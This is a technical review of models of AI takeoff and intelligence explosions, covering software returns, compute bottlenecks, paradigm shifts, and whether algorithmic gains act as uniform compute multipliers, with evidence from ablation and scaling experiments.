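| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
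|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

A year's worth of progress means the combined progress from better software and more compute in a recent year. Forethought assumes that each contributed half, so three years of progress on fixed hardware require six years' worth of software progress. In a variant where AI takes over research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, mainly because it starts with a higher $r$ and a more distant ceiling.

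Forethought says the model follows smooth trends. The model leaves out the possibility that superhuman AI finds radically new forms of progress, and that the current paradigm stops yielding improvements soon after AI automates research. It therefore gives too little probability to both very large and very small explosions. Correcting both omissions might not move the median much, because the corrections would shift it in opposite directions, but it would change the 20% figure, which depends on the upper tail.

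Forethought also considers what it would take to fit 30 years of progress into one. In the model, this requires about 30 OOMs of further efficiency, roughly twice the most distant ceiling. Forethought thinks a more likely route is a major paradigm shift that brings massive progress without much more effective compute. The model cannot represent this route because it converts increases in the level of software, $S$, into years of progress, with 10 OOMs counting as ten years. Its equations do not allow AI to become far more capable while $S$ stays nearly the same.

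### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, models the whole path from current AI to superintelligence and lets compute keep growing. It divides research into coding and research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results.

For coding, the modellers extrapolate AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. They convert the trend over time into a trend in effective compute and extend it until AI could replace a company's entire coding staff. The estimate depends on the same condition as Davidson's training requirement, applied here to today's training process and full coding automation.

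Once AI writes all the code, experiments become the main constraint. More coding labour cannot fully make up for a shortage of experiment compute, or vice versa. Research taste multiplies the value of the experiments the laboratory can run. In the model, the best researcher in a thousand gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher, and AI systems' taste keeps improving with effective compute, beyond the human range.

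This makes it possible for progress to accelerate through taste alone. Suppose taste doubles $m$ times whenever effective compute doubles. If compute is fixed and faster coding no longer helps, research output is proportional to $S^{m}$, and the growth law becomes

$$\frac{dS}{dt} \propto S^{m} \times S^{1-\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} \propto S^{m-\beta}$$

The growth rate rises if $m$ is greater than $\beta$, meaning that taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The modellers call this a taste-only singularity. It occurs in 38% of simulations with the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers. If only taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the last in the median case. Takeoff can still be fast without a taste-only singularity, because compute keeps growing.

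The estimate of $m$ is weak. The modellers infer how quickly AI's taste will improve from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other skills. They then extrapolate the relation far beyond the best human researchers, where nobody can know whether each further step in skill is worth as much as the last.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the modellers, finds it plausible that current AI has difficulty learning continuously on the job and needs large amounts of data, but doubts that AI must overcome either limit before it can automate AI research. Paradigm shifts would then follow soon after automation. Kokotajlo also raises the idea of giving new paradigms some chance each year of changing the slope of the time-horizon trend, but the main forecast uses a smooth curve.

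### Compute as a bottleneck

How much a shortage of chips matters depends on whether researchers can replace experiments with thought. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. Above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1 they are complements, and the scarcer input holds back the total. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for explosive growth on fixed hardware in each case. With $\gamma$ as the weight of compute, it is:

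| Labour and compute | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Substitutes ($\sigma$ above 1) | $\lambda > \beta$ |
| In between ($\sigma$ equal to 1) | $(1-\gamma)\lambda > \beta$ |
| Complements ($\sigma$ below 1) | $\beta < 0$ |

Forethought assumes that $\sigma$ is exactly 1. If $\sigma$ is lower, the extra AI researchers eventually run out of experiments, and progress can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, even a constant team of human researchers would be enough for explosive growth, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

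Whitfill and Wu estimate $\sigma$ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies responded by using far more compute per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a $\sigma$ of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. However, the largest training runs also grew, so experiments near the frontier became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu count these experiments instead of raw compute, they get a $\sigma$ of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

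The data cannot show which version is right. They contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Ordinary efficiency gains do not remove the bottleneck in the second version, because they help frontier training runs grow as much as they help experiments. A change of paradigm might remove it if small experiments then reliably showed what works at full scale, or if the new designs needed little training compute. Researchers could then test many more ideas on the same chips. Lifland gives a similar reason for expecting a somewhat faster takeoff than the AI Futures Model produces: a laboratory with abundant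 AI labour could move to research that needs less compute.

### The present strength of the loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the feedback condition in a more general form. They work with elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. If better software raises AI capability with an elasticity of $e_1$, and higher capability raises the rate of software improvement with an elasticity of $e_2$, progress accelerates on fixed inputs when

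$$e_1 \times e_2 > \beta$$

Forethought uses $p$ in place of this product, and the AI Futures Model uses $m$. Cunningham and colleagues let the elasticities change over time, so an acceleration can start and then stop when data, compute or human judgement runs short.

By their rough calculation, the condition holds if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, and think it has been increasing. METR (2026), in a note by two of the same researchers, calls the calibration a very loose first draft and says nobody can yet rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Automation is moving quickly in any case. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where AI did 1% of research and development work largely on its own in March 2026 and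 26% by August.

### How short each round can get

The doubling times in Forethought's median case shrink towards zero, which treats improvement as a continuous process. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that improvement happens in rounds, and calls the time each round takes the generation time. Software can become infinitely good by a finite date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before then. If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into four years. If the $n$th round takes $1/n$ years, the total time has no limit. And if no round can be shorter than, say, a week, growth never becomes infinite in a finite time, however large the gain from each round.

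Ord considers a minimum generation time very likely. Forethought's variant with retraining partly accounts for this by spending some of the software gains on shorter training runs, which hardly changes the probabilities. But it lets the training runs keep getting shorter for as long as progress accelerates. With a minimum, progress could still be dangerously fast, but it would speed up only until the generations could get no shorter, continue for a while at a fast exponential rate, and then level off near a ceiling.

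Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period cannot establish whether growth will explode, because that depends on returns at levels of software that nobody has reached. An $r$ of 1.2 today is some evidence of acceleration, but it is weak evidence about returns after several more OOMs, and weaker still if the basic design of AI has changed by then.

### Where a paradigm change could enter

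Chan and colleagues count novel paradigms as software advances, alongside more efficient training and inference, better training data and improved research management. Their examples of novel paradigms are early reasoning models, which stay within the present paradigm. Their equations represent all these advances as increases in a single quantity, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how this quantity should weigh new capabilities against efficiency gains. A deeper paradigm change could be added to these models in three places.

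A new paradigm could raise the level of software. In Forethought's median case without a ceiling, a sudden thousandfold improvement equals ten doublings and saves a little over three months. With a ceiling 60 doublings away, the same jump immediately lowers $r$ from 1.2 to 1, because the model treats it as progress towards a fixed limit. With such a ceiling, a discovery that opened a new field of research would leave researchers with lower returns than before.

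A paradigm change could also alter $r$, by making new ideas easier to find or experiments less important. If $r$ doubled to 2.4 and $p$ stayed the same, the infinite series of doublings would take about three months in total instead of 11. If new ideas became scarce within the present paradigm and $r$ fell to 0.6, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last, and the first ten would take seven and a half months instead of three.

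The last place where a change of paradigm could enter the model is the ceiling. Ord distinguishes the limits of intelligence from the limits of an algorithmic paradigm, since even the best possible neural network may fall far short of what other software could do with the same compute. Forethought's ceiling includes gains from fundamentally better learning algorithms, so it represents the limits of software in general. The evidence for $r$, however, comes mostly from deep learning. The model draws one line from today's returns to that distant ceiling, and so assumes that research moves smoothly through any paradigms in between. If neural networks have their own ceiling only 20 doublings away, the same rule brings $r$ below 1 after four doublings instead of just after ten, and any further acceleration would require a new design.

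## What a single compute multiplier can and cannot express

To include a change of paradigm in any of these models, somebody has to state its size in OOMs. That number depends on how much compute the old and new designs use when researchers compare them. A single number sometimes summarizes the comparison well, but often it doesn't, and for some changes no such number exists.

### When one number is enough

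A single number can describe a compute-equivalent gain only if the gain is the same at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) explains that one test at any scale is then enough to find it.

Even a small difference in slope rules this out. Suppose the loss above the floor falls as compute to the power −0.05 under the old design and −0.06 under the new one. The two designs perform equally well when

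$$C_{\text{old}}^{0.05} \propto C_{\text{new}}^{0.06}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}} \propto C_{\text{new}}^{0.2}$$

Five orders of magnitude (OOMs) of extra compute therefore add one OOM to the multiplier. If the new design's multiplier is 10 at $10^{24}$ FLOP, it is 100 at $10^{29}$. A forecaster who measured 10 at the smaller scale and still used it at the larger one would be too low by one OOM, which is a quarter of the effective-compute gap in Davidson's best-guess takeoff.

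The same pair of curves also gives two measures of how much better the new design is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes a reduction in the compute needed for a given capability from an increase in the capability reached with a given amount of compute. The two measures agree under a uniform multiplier but differ with the slopes above. If the new design at $10^{24}$ FLOP matches the old one at $10^{26}$, the gain is a factor of 100. But the new design needs about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to match the old one at $10^{24}$, which is a gain of only 46.

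In practice the gap could be much wider. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, roughly estimates that the compute needed for a given capability will fall 20-fold in a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Progress at the frontier may be slower than this, and *GATE* warns that effective compute does not distinguish reaching old capabilities with less compute from gaining new ones. Forethought treats its ceiling of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude as room for more capability at fixed compute. It expects much less room for cutting compute at fixed capability, since nobody could train human-level AI with the compute that GPT-4 uses for a single step of its output.

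A compute multiplier also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each input, trained with more compute every year. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their multiplier over ordinary Transformers stays at 2. The series introduces no new algorithms, so a forecaster who extrapolates the 63% is extrapolating the growth of compute. On fixed hardware, the case software-feedback models describe, growth from this source would stop.

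### Two OOMs or twenty

The choice of units caused a misunderstanding about Forethought's model. When Forethought suggested that a paradigm shift could bring massive progress "without significant increases in effective compute", a reader objected that effective compute rises by definition whenever capabilities do, and asked whether Davidson meant that no amount of compute would be enough under the old paradigm.

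Davidson replied with a different case, a hypothetical paradigm in which each doubling of compute improves capabilities as much as a thousandfold increase does today. A factor of 1,000 is 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) and a doubling is about 0.3, so 1 OOM under the new paradigm is worth about 10 under the old. If researchers then make the new paradigm 100 times more efficient, they gain 2 OOMs measured in its own units, or about 20 measured in the old ones.

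The table compares this paradigm with the two milder cases, starting each from a gain of 10 at $10^{24}$ FLOP:

| Compute used by the new design | Uniform multiplier | Slopes of 0.05 and 0.06 | Davidson's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| $10^{25}$ | 10 | 16 | about $10^{10}$ |
| $10^{26}$ | 10 | 25 | about $10^{19}$ |
| $10^{29}$ | 10 | 100 | about $10^{46}$ |

Both 2 and 20 OOMs are correct, but they give very different forecasts. At the recent rate of about 1 OOM a year, 2 OOMs would be two years of progress and 20 would be twenty years. Twenty OOMs would also exceed even the highest ceiling in Forethought's range, while 2 would cover only a small part of the distance to the ceiling. A modeller who adds a new paradigm to a model therefore has to restate the ceiling in the same units.

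### Capabilities that the old design never reaches

A new design's compute multiplier over an old one can become infinite. Suppose the old design's loss levels off at some value, however much compute it gets, and approaches that value with an exponent of 0.05. Each halving of the remaining distance then takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times more compute. If the new design's loss falls steadily past that level, the measured gain rises by a factor of a million, then by another million, and then has no finite value, because no amount of compute would let the old design match the new one. This would look like an explosion on a chart of software efficiency, although the new design had improved at an even pace.

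Epoch AI encountered a mild form of the problem in a study of image classifiers, where estimates of the pace of progress differed by about a factor of ten depending on the performance threshold. If the threshold is easy, early models can reach it with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. If it is hard, early models might need "arbitrary amounts of compute" to reach it, so algorithms seem to explain nearly all of the progress.

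A compute multiplier is undefined beyond the old design's limit, because no amount of compute would let the old design match the new one there. Software efficiency then has no growth rate, and multiplying it by the number of chips is meaningless. One fix is to measure everything in the new design's compute from then on, but this only works once the new design exists and researchers have measured how its performance scales with compute, which is too late for a forecast.

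### Is an ordering enough?

How serious this is depends on what the forecaster needs. If the only question is when AI will cross certain thresholds, such as readily doing 20% and then 100% of tasks, effective compute is just a label for levels of capability. Squaring every label would keep the levels in order and leave the dates unchanged. A capability beyond the old design's reach can be labeled with any number higher than the rest.

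This defence is right about thresholds, but takeoff models also use distances, which an ordering doesn't determine. The growth law links research effort to percentage growth in software, and the gap and the ceiling are both measured in orders of magnitude.

A change of units doesn't affect the result if the modeller applies it consistently. In Davidson's example, software doubles ten times as often in the old units, which makes $r$ ten times as large, but each doubling adds only a tenth as much to AI's research ability. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of $r$ and the gain per doubling, which stays the same. Errors arise when a modeller combines returns estimated for the old design with a level of software measured for the new one. Whatever the units, nobody has evidence about returns within a paradigm that doesn't exist yet.

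There is little evidence about distances, even within deep learning. Forethought first estimates that training efficiency doubles every six months. It shortens this to three months when it measures software in equivalent copies of an AI worker, because it judges that new capabilities are worth more than extra copies. To illustrate the results, it uses AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that 6 OOMs of effective compute are worth 8 OOMs of rank within a profession. Rank only gives an order and stops at the best person alive, so Forethought extends it by assuming that each further step would be as large as the step from a median expert to a top one.

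### One number for many abilities

A single multiplier also implies that an advance helps every ability equally. Suppose a new design multiplies effective compute by 1,000 for mathematics and by 2 for programming. The geometric mean is about 45, which is too low for mathematics and too high for programming. If programming is the bottleneck in AI research, the factor that matters for takeoff is close to 2.

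Existing systems already differ in this way. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026. It led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering. A forecaster who knew only the index could not tell whether mathematics or software engineering had improved, and a new paradigm could make the imbalance much larger.

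Some advances hardly show up as gains in training efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues mention Flash Attention, which organises a Transformer's calculations to save time and energy without reducing the number of operations. They also mention training models to follow instructions, which makes them far more useful without making pretraining more efficient.

### A fixed link from effective compute to capability

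A forecast of one ability avoids averaging across abilities, but it still needs a curve that converts effective compute into that ability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write AI's time horizon $Y$ as

$$Y = F(AC)$$

where $C$ is training compute and $A$ is the algorithmic multiplier. At first they require only that $F$ is smooth enough to differentiate. They then point out that compute and time horizon both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, so effective compute also grows steadily. A given percentage increase in effective compute must then always lengthen the time horizon by the same percentage, which makes $F$ a power law. Their estimate of the exponent is about 0.45, so a time horizon a hundred times longer takes about 4.4 OOMs.

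If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's projections of its spending and find that a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.

A new paradigm can enter this model only through $A$, because $F$ is the same before and after, so the model can't represent a change of slope. If the exponent under a new design were 0.9, the hundredfold increase would take 2.2 OOMs, and no single value of $A$ could reproduce this at every scale. Whitfill and colleagues also use a power law, which has no upper limit, so they assume that the methods of any given year would reach any time horizon with enough compute. A deep change of paradigm would put that assumption in doubt.

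Whitfill and colleagues tested the curve on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The slopes were similar over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. This is useful evidence about improvements within the present paradigm, but it doesn't test a change of paradigm, because both families are Transformers. They say they cannot guarantee that the relation will hold after 2025.

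### Byrnes's case for a cheap and sudden paradigm

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects a new AI design to make today's curves irrelevant. He believes that large language models, even with better training and tools, will never found a company and build it into a billion-dollar business without human help. People can do such things, so some algorithm can. Byrnes thinks this algorithm is mostly in the human cortex, a fairly uniform structure that starts out knowing almost nothing. The cortex's design has to fit in a small genome, yet it has produced farming, science and rockets. He infers from this that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that AI researchers have yet to discover.

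Two guesses turn this into a forecast of sudden takeoff. The first is that training a human-level system of this kind would take about one gaming graphics card, or less than a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. The second is that very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, separates the first impressive results from superintelligence. By Byrnes's account, the scenario *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

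The second guess rests on a difference in how systems learn. Language models imitate human text, which makes them useful early but limits how capable they can become. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games from scratch. Its developers would face most of the difficulty before it could do anything that language models can't, and by then few problems would remain that could stop it from going further. Byrnes estimates that the whole transition would take zero to two years, even if AI did none of the research.

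The argument is weakest at its starting point, the limit on language models, which Byrnes says is a belief that the essay will not defend. The brain shows that a better learning algorithm exists, but it doesn't show that today's designs can't reach the same abilities less efficiently, or that people can find the better algorithm soon. As an example of how long a simple idea can go undiscovered, Byrnes cites the study of cause and effect, which confused researchers for decades until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it. Byrnes also expects language models to help find the new paradigm only in the way that search engines and programming tools do. If AI systems did most of the research instead, the date of the discovery would depend on the progress that takeoff models describe.

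### Describing a change after the fact

Defenders of effective compute can reply that a multiplier will describe any such change once it has happened. But Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), lists training on human feedback, long reasoning before an answer and the use of images among changes that efficiency does not really capture. A reader of the first version, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, disagreed about human feedback and long reasoning, because a much smaller model with these methods can match a larger one without them, which makes the saving measurable. However, the saving can be measured only on tasks that the older models could do, and the same reader added that training on checkable tasks had made possible mathematics and programming that were far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4.

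A compute multiplier can represent Byrnes's own paradigm if the old design would eventually reach the same capabilities. Suppose the new paradigm needs a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Davidson's best guess for training AI that can do all cognitive tasks with 2020 methods is $10^{36}$ FLOP. The multiplier is then $5 \times 10^{13}$, or 13.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs).

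A modeller could enter a software efficiency gain of 13.7 orders of magnitude into the Full Takeoff Model, but its equations would hardly ever produce one. With Davidson's returns of 1.25, a gain that large requires cumulative research to grow about a hundred-billion-fold, whereas Byrnes expects it to take a few dozen person-years at most after the first good results. A single multiplier can therefore record a paradigm change but is of little help in forecasting one, because its size becomes known only when the change is over.

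### Poor early versions

Greenblatt makes a better objection to Byrnes in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, arguing that weaker versions of the new paradigm will come first. Developers will combine them with language models and run them on very large clusters. More than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will probably have used far more compute to train a system that automates much of AI research. Progress might then depart from the existing trend gradually. Greenblatt adds that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick results, since a 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, yet they took years to develop.

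Byrnes answers that poor early versions will attract little notice, because language models will already do everything those versions can. Byrnes also asks what would keep limiting an already impressive system during hundreds of person-years of further work. Greenblatt suggests inefficiency, since the first versions might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and removing that factor would take time.

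Byrnes's compute estimate gives some support to this reply. Large training runs now use about $10^{26}$ FLOP, 5,000 times what Byrnes thinks the finished design would need. A version 5,000 times less efficient could therefore reach the same level in a large data centre, if it kept improving with scale. At the recent rate of software progress, about threefold a year, researchers would take almost eight years to close that efficiency gap. Byrnes thinks they would be much quicker, and cites the history of language models, where changes to the core learning algorithm since the Transformer have probably improved efficiency less than tenfold. On this reading, a field gets close to its best algorithm soon after it finds the right idea, though Byrnes does not consider the analogy strong evidence.

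Greenblatt also uses board games to estimate how long a system might spend in the human range. Going from a skilled Go player to far beyond the best one, a climb of 5.5 standard deviations, would take AlphaZero roughly 30 to 300 times more compute. Greenblatt expects smaller gains from compute when AI matches top experts in general, about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase. The same climb would then take nearly 40,000 times more compute. That would be slow if the supply of compute had to grow first, but quick if enough data centres were already sitting idle.

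Whether a poor start smooths the transition also depends on the slope of the new design. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes advances that help little, or even do harm, at small scale but become useful at large scale. If the old design has a slope of 0.05 and the new one 0.06, a first version that wastes nine tenths of its compute needs a million times more compute than a polished version would to match the old design. Compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so this delay would last nearly ten years, and people would have time to notice the new design before it caught up. In Davidson's example, the same clumsy version needs only 13 times more compute, which is less than two years of growth. If the discovery comes late, when training runs already use more compute than the clumsy version needs to catch up, even a bad first attempt beats the old design at once.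 Forethought makes the same point about the Transformer: if nobody had found it until 2026, an awful implementation might have been 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times.

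## Controlled experiments on past algorithmic advances

Researchers can test whether real advances act as uniform multipliers by training old and new designs side by side at several scales, but they did little of this with language models before 2025. The usual estimates of software progress come from the published results of historical models and rely on an assumption about scale that is hard to check using those results.

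### The estimate from historical models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all scored on the same few bodies of text. They fitted a scaling law that includes the date:

$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{at})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{bt})^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of training text and $t$ is the number of years since a reference date. The terms $e^{at}$ and $e^{bt}$ represent better algorithms, so a model from one year later performs as if it had $e^{a}$ times the parameters and $e^{b}$ times the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so software alone raises effective compute by a factor of $e^{a+b}$ a year. In the fit, the compute needed for a given loss halves about every eight months, an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold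 over roughly the decade to 2023.

In this equation, progress depends only on the date, and it multiplies a small model's resources by the same factor as a large one's. Ho and colleagues also estimated the Transformer's contribution at 7.2-fold, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7. They gave it a constant effect on the loss, so if its advantage grew with compute, that would show up in the time trend instead. Versions of the equation in which the exponents change over time fitted almost as well. It is hard to tell from the historical record whether progress depends only on the date or also on scale, because later models were also larger.

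Ho and colleagues were cautious about the total. They never directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain, and they warned that the extrapolation neglects scale-dependence. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by a member of the same team, adds the problem that the equation treats all laboratories as having equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

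### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach and colleagues used ablations to look for the 22,000-fold gain. They replaced one component at a time in a modern Transformer with its predecessor and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. The Transformer had 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Most components made little difference. Training with an older activation function took 1.17 times as much compute as training with a newer one, and older learning-rate schedules took less than 1.05 times as much as newer ones. The largest gains came from normalizing signals before each block of the network instead of after it, and from the optimizer AdamW, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training. Without these changes, training took 1.87 and 1.67 times as much compute, respectively. Papers that introduced a method usually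 reported larger gains than researchers measured in later tests.

The gains also did not multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together, the model needed only 1.33 times the compute, although multiplying the separate results gives 3.55. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit one another. A modeller who multiplies published gains will therefore overstate progress, even if each gain is correct.

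The modern Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at this scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from other studies that the innovations they did not test add less than another factor of ten, which puts the total efficiency gain below a factor of 100.

### LSTMs, Transformers and the Chinchilla correction

To find the rest, they trained both designs at a range of sizes, with Transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size. When the target was a loss of 3.4 above the irreducible floor, an LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute. When the target was 2.5 above the floor, it needed 29 times as much. The fitted curves are

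$$L_{\text{LSTM}} - 1.9 = 39.7\,C^{-0.067}, \qquad L_{\text{Transformer}} - 1.9 = 86.2\,C^{-0.093}$$

To match the Transformer, the LSTM's compute has to grow as the Transformer's compute to the power 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore makes its advantage about 2.4 times larger. At the compute typical in 2017, the extrapolated gap is about 77-fold, above the top of Ho and colleagues' range.

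The refinements since 2017 raised the Transformer's scaling exponent only from 0.089 to 0.093. If this small difference is real and persists, it would still double the refinements' value over seven orders of magnitude of compute, so treating their benefit as uniform becomes less accurate over larger ranges of compute.

The second scale-dependent advance that Gundlach and colleagues found was a better rule for dividing training compute between model size and data, rather than a new architecture. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute for larger models, with parameters rising as $C^{0.73}$ and data as $C^{0.27}$, where $C$ is training compute. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that the two should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gain from this correction without training models, by assuming Chinchilla's formula for the loss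 and calculating how much compute the older rule wasted. The two rules perform about equally well near $10^{20}$ FLOP, but Chinchilla's advantage grows above that scale, and by 2023 it amounted to about a 3.7-fold gain in compute efficiency.

Early versions of the work, including the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML, put the total at 6,930-fold by 2023. The November 2026 revision puts it at 3,360-fold and attributes 88% of that, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs), to the two scale-dependent changes. Those two changes account for a factor of about 1,300, and everything else for a factor of less than 3. The revised total covers 3.5 of the 4.3 OOMs in Ho and colleagues' estimate. Better data, better tokenization and many small untested innovations could account for the remaining 0.8.

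These totals are fragile. The training runs stopped at about $10^{18}$ FLOP, so the result for 2023 relies on extending the curves over several OOMs, which Epoch AI calls heroic. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves pinned to the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP. Uneven tuning may also distort the totals, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and put much less effort into LSTMs. Switching off dropout, a customary setting, cut one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, and a few more discoveries of that kind might change its slope. The measured rise from 7.9 to 29 is enough to show that the gain was not uniform over the range tested, but the thousandfold figures are guesses about how far the pattern continues.

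### A growth rate that depends on the reference

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old design a forecaster uses as the reference. The mixture-of-experts Transformers described earlier improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers. If every gain were uniform, the choice of reference would not matter, because a method that is always three times as efficient as its predecessor adds the same factor of three whether the comparison starts from that predecessor or from something older.

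Both rates are valid, but only one can be right for a given takeoff model. Davidson measures his gap of 4 OOMs relative to 2020 algorithms, which were already Transformers. A growth rate of 63% adds about 0.2 OOMs a year, or 1.7 OOMs over the eight years of his toy calculation. A modeller who used this rate would close over 40% of the gap with progress that does not exist when measured relative to 2020 algorithms.

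The 0% figure may be too low, however, because it is based on a constant twofold efficiency gain from mixture-of-experts designs. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, 7-fold at $10^{22}$ FLOP in one and 20-fold at $10^{20}$ FLOP in the other. In both studies, the gain rose with compute.

The choice of reference also affects estimates of $r$, the returns to software research. With the slopes above, a tenfold increase in compute equals 1.39 OOMs of effective compute in LSTM units. A takeoff model counts 1 OOM of this as hardware and the other 0.39 as software, which the growth law treats as the result of research. The resulting estimate of $r$ is too high for a world in which the supply of chips has stopped growing.

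Forethought uses the earlier version of the experiments to estimate the size of the error. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency relative to an LSTM rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. If compute had stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling every 13 months. On these figures, $r$ on fixed compute should be a little over half its measured value. Forethought's 2025 takeoff model already makes nearly the same correction for the same reason, multiplying $r$ by 9/16 based on data from image recognition.

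Almost all of the 155-fold rise comes from the switch to Transformers. The other advances that Gundlach and colleagues count together give about a 2.7-fold rise over eight years, or one doubling every five or six years. A growth law that spreads the gain from the switch evenly over the whole period therefore underestimates progress in the year of the switch and overestimates it in the years that followed.

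### Gains that grow and gains that shrink

One transition cannot establish a general pattern, but other experiments suggest that many gains vary with scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* divides advances into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. From published results, it estimates a 20- to 50-fold gain from the Transformer, a 7- to 11-fold gain from mixture-of-experts, and a less than twofold gain from each compute-independent advance. Its own tests used GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

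Two further studies used larger models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares newer optimizers with AdamW. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) tests Transformers that start with few layers and gain more during training. A figure below 1 in the table means the method wastes training compute.

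| Advance | Gain at smaller scale | Gain at larger scale |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization, rotary encoding and Flash Attention together | 3.5 (50 million parameters) | 1.8 (110 million) |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | 0.67 (50 million) | 0.93 (110 million) |
| Sparse attention, which skips most earlier words | 0.52 (50 million) | 0.96 (110 million) |
| Newer optimizers | 1.4 (100 million) | 1.1 (1.2 billion) |
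| Adding layers during training | 1.55 ($10^{20}$ FLOP) | 1.8 ($1.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP) |

The first row fits the classification poorly, because it covers the compute-independent methods and their combined gain halved. The test was rough, since it used only two model sizes and stopped training long before the models had finished improving. The figures for the two attention methods are also slightly inconsistent. In the larger model, both methods ended with a slightly lower loss than the unmodified design, which should mean a gain of at least 1 by the study's own definition.

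The decline in optimizer gains with scale is also uncertain. According to *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), differences in how well researchers tune AdamW can shift the measured gain by 0.2 to 0.3, which is about the size of the whole decline. Chen and colleagues cite work in which Muon, one of the newer optimizers, keeps a 40% advantage at every scale once its settings are scaled correctly. Tuning one optimizer better than the other can therefore make a uniform multiplier look like a shrinking one, or the reverse.

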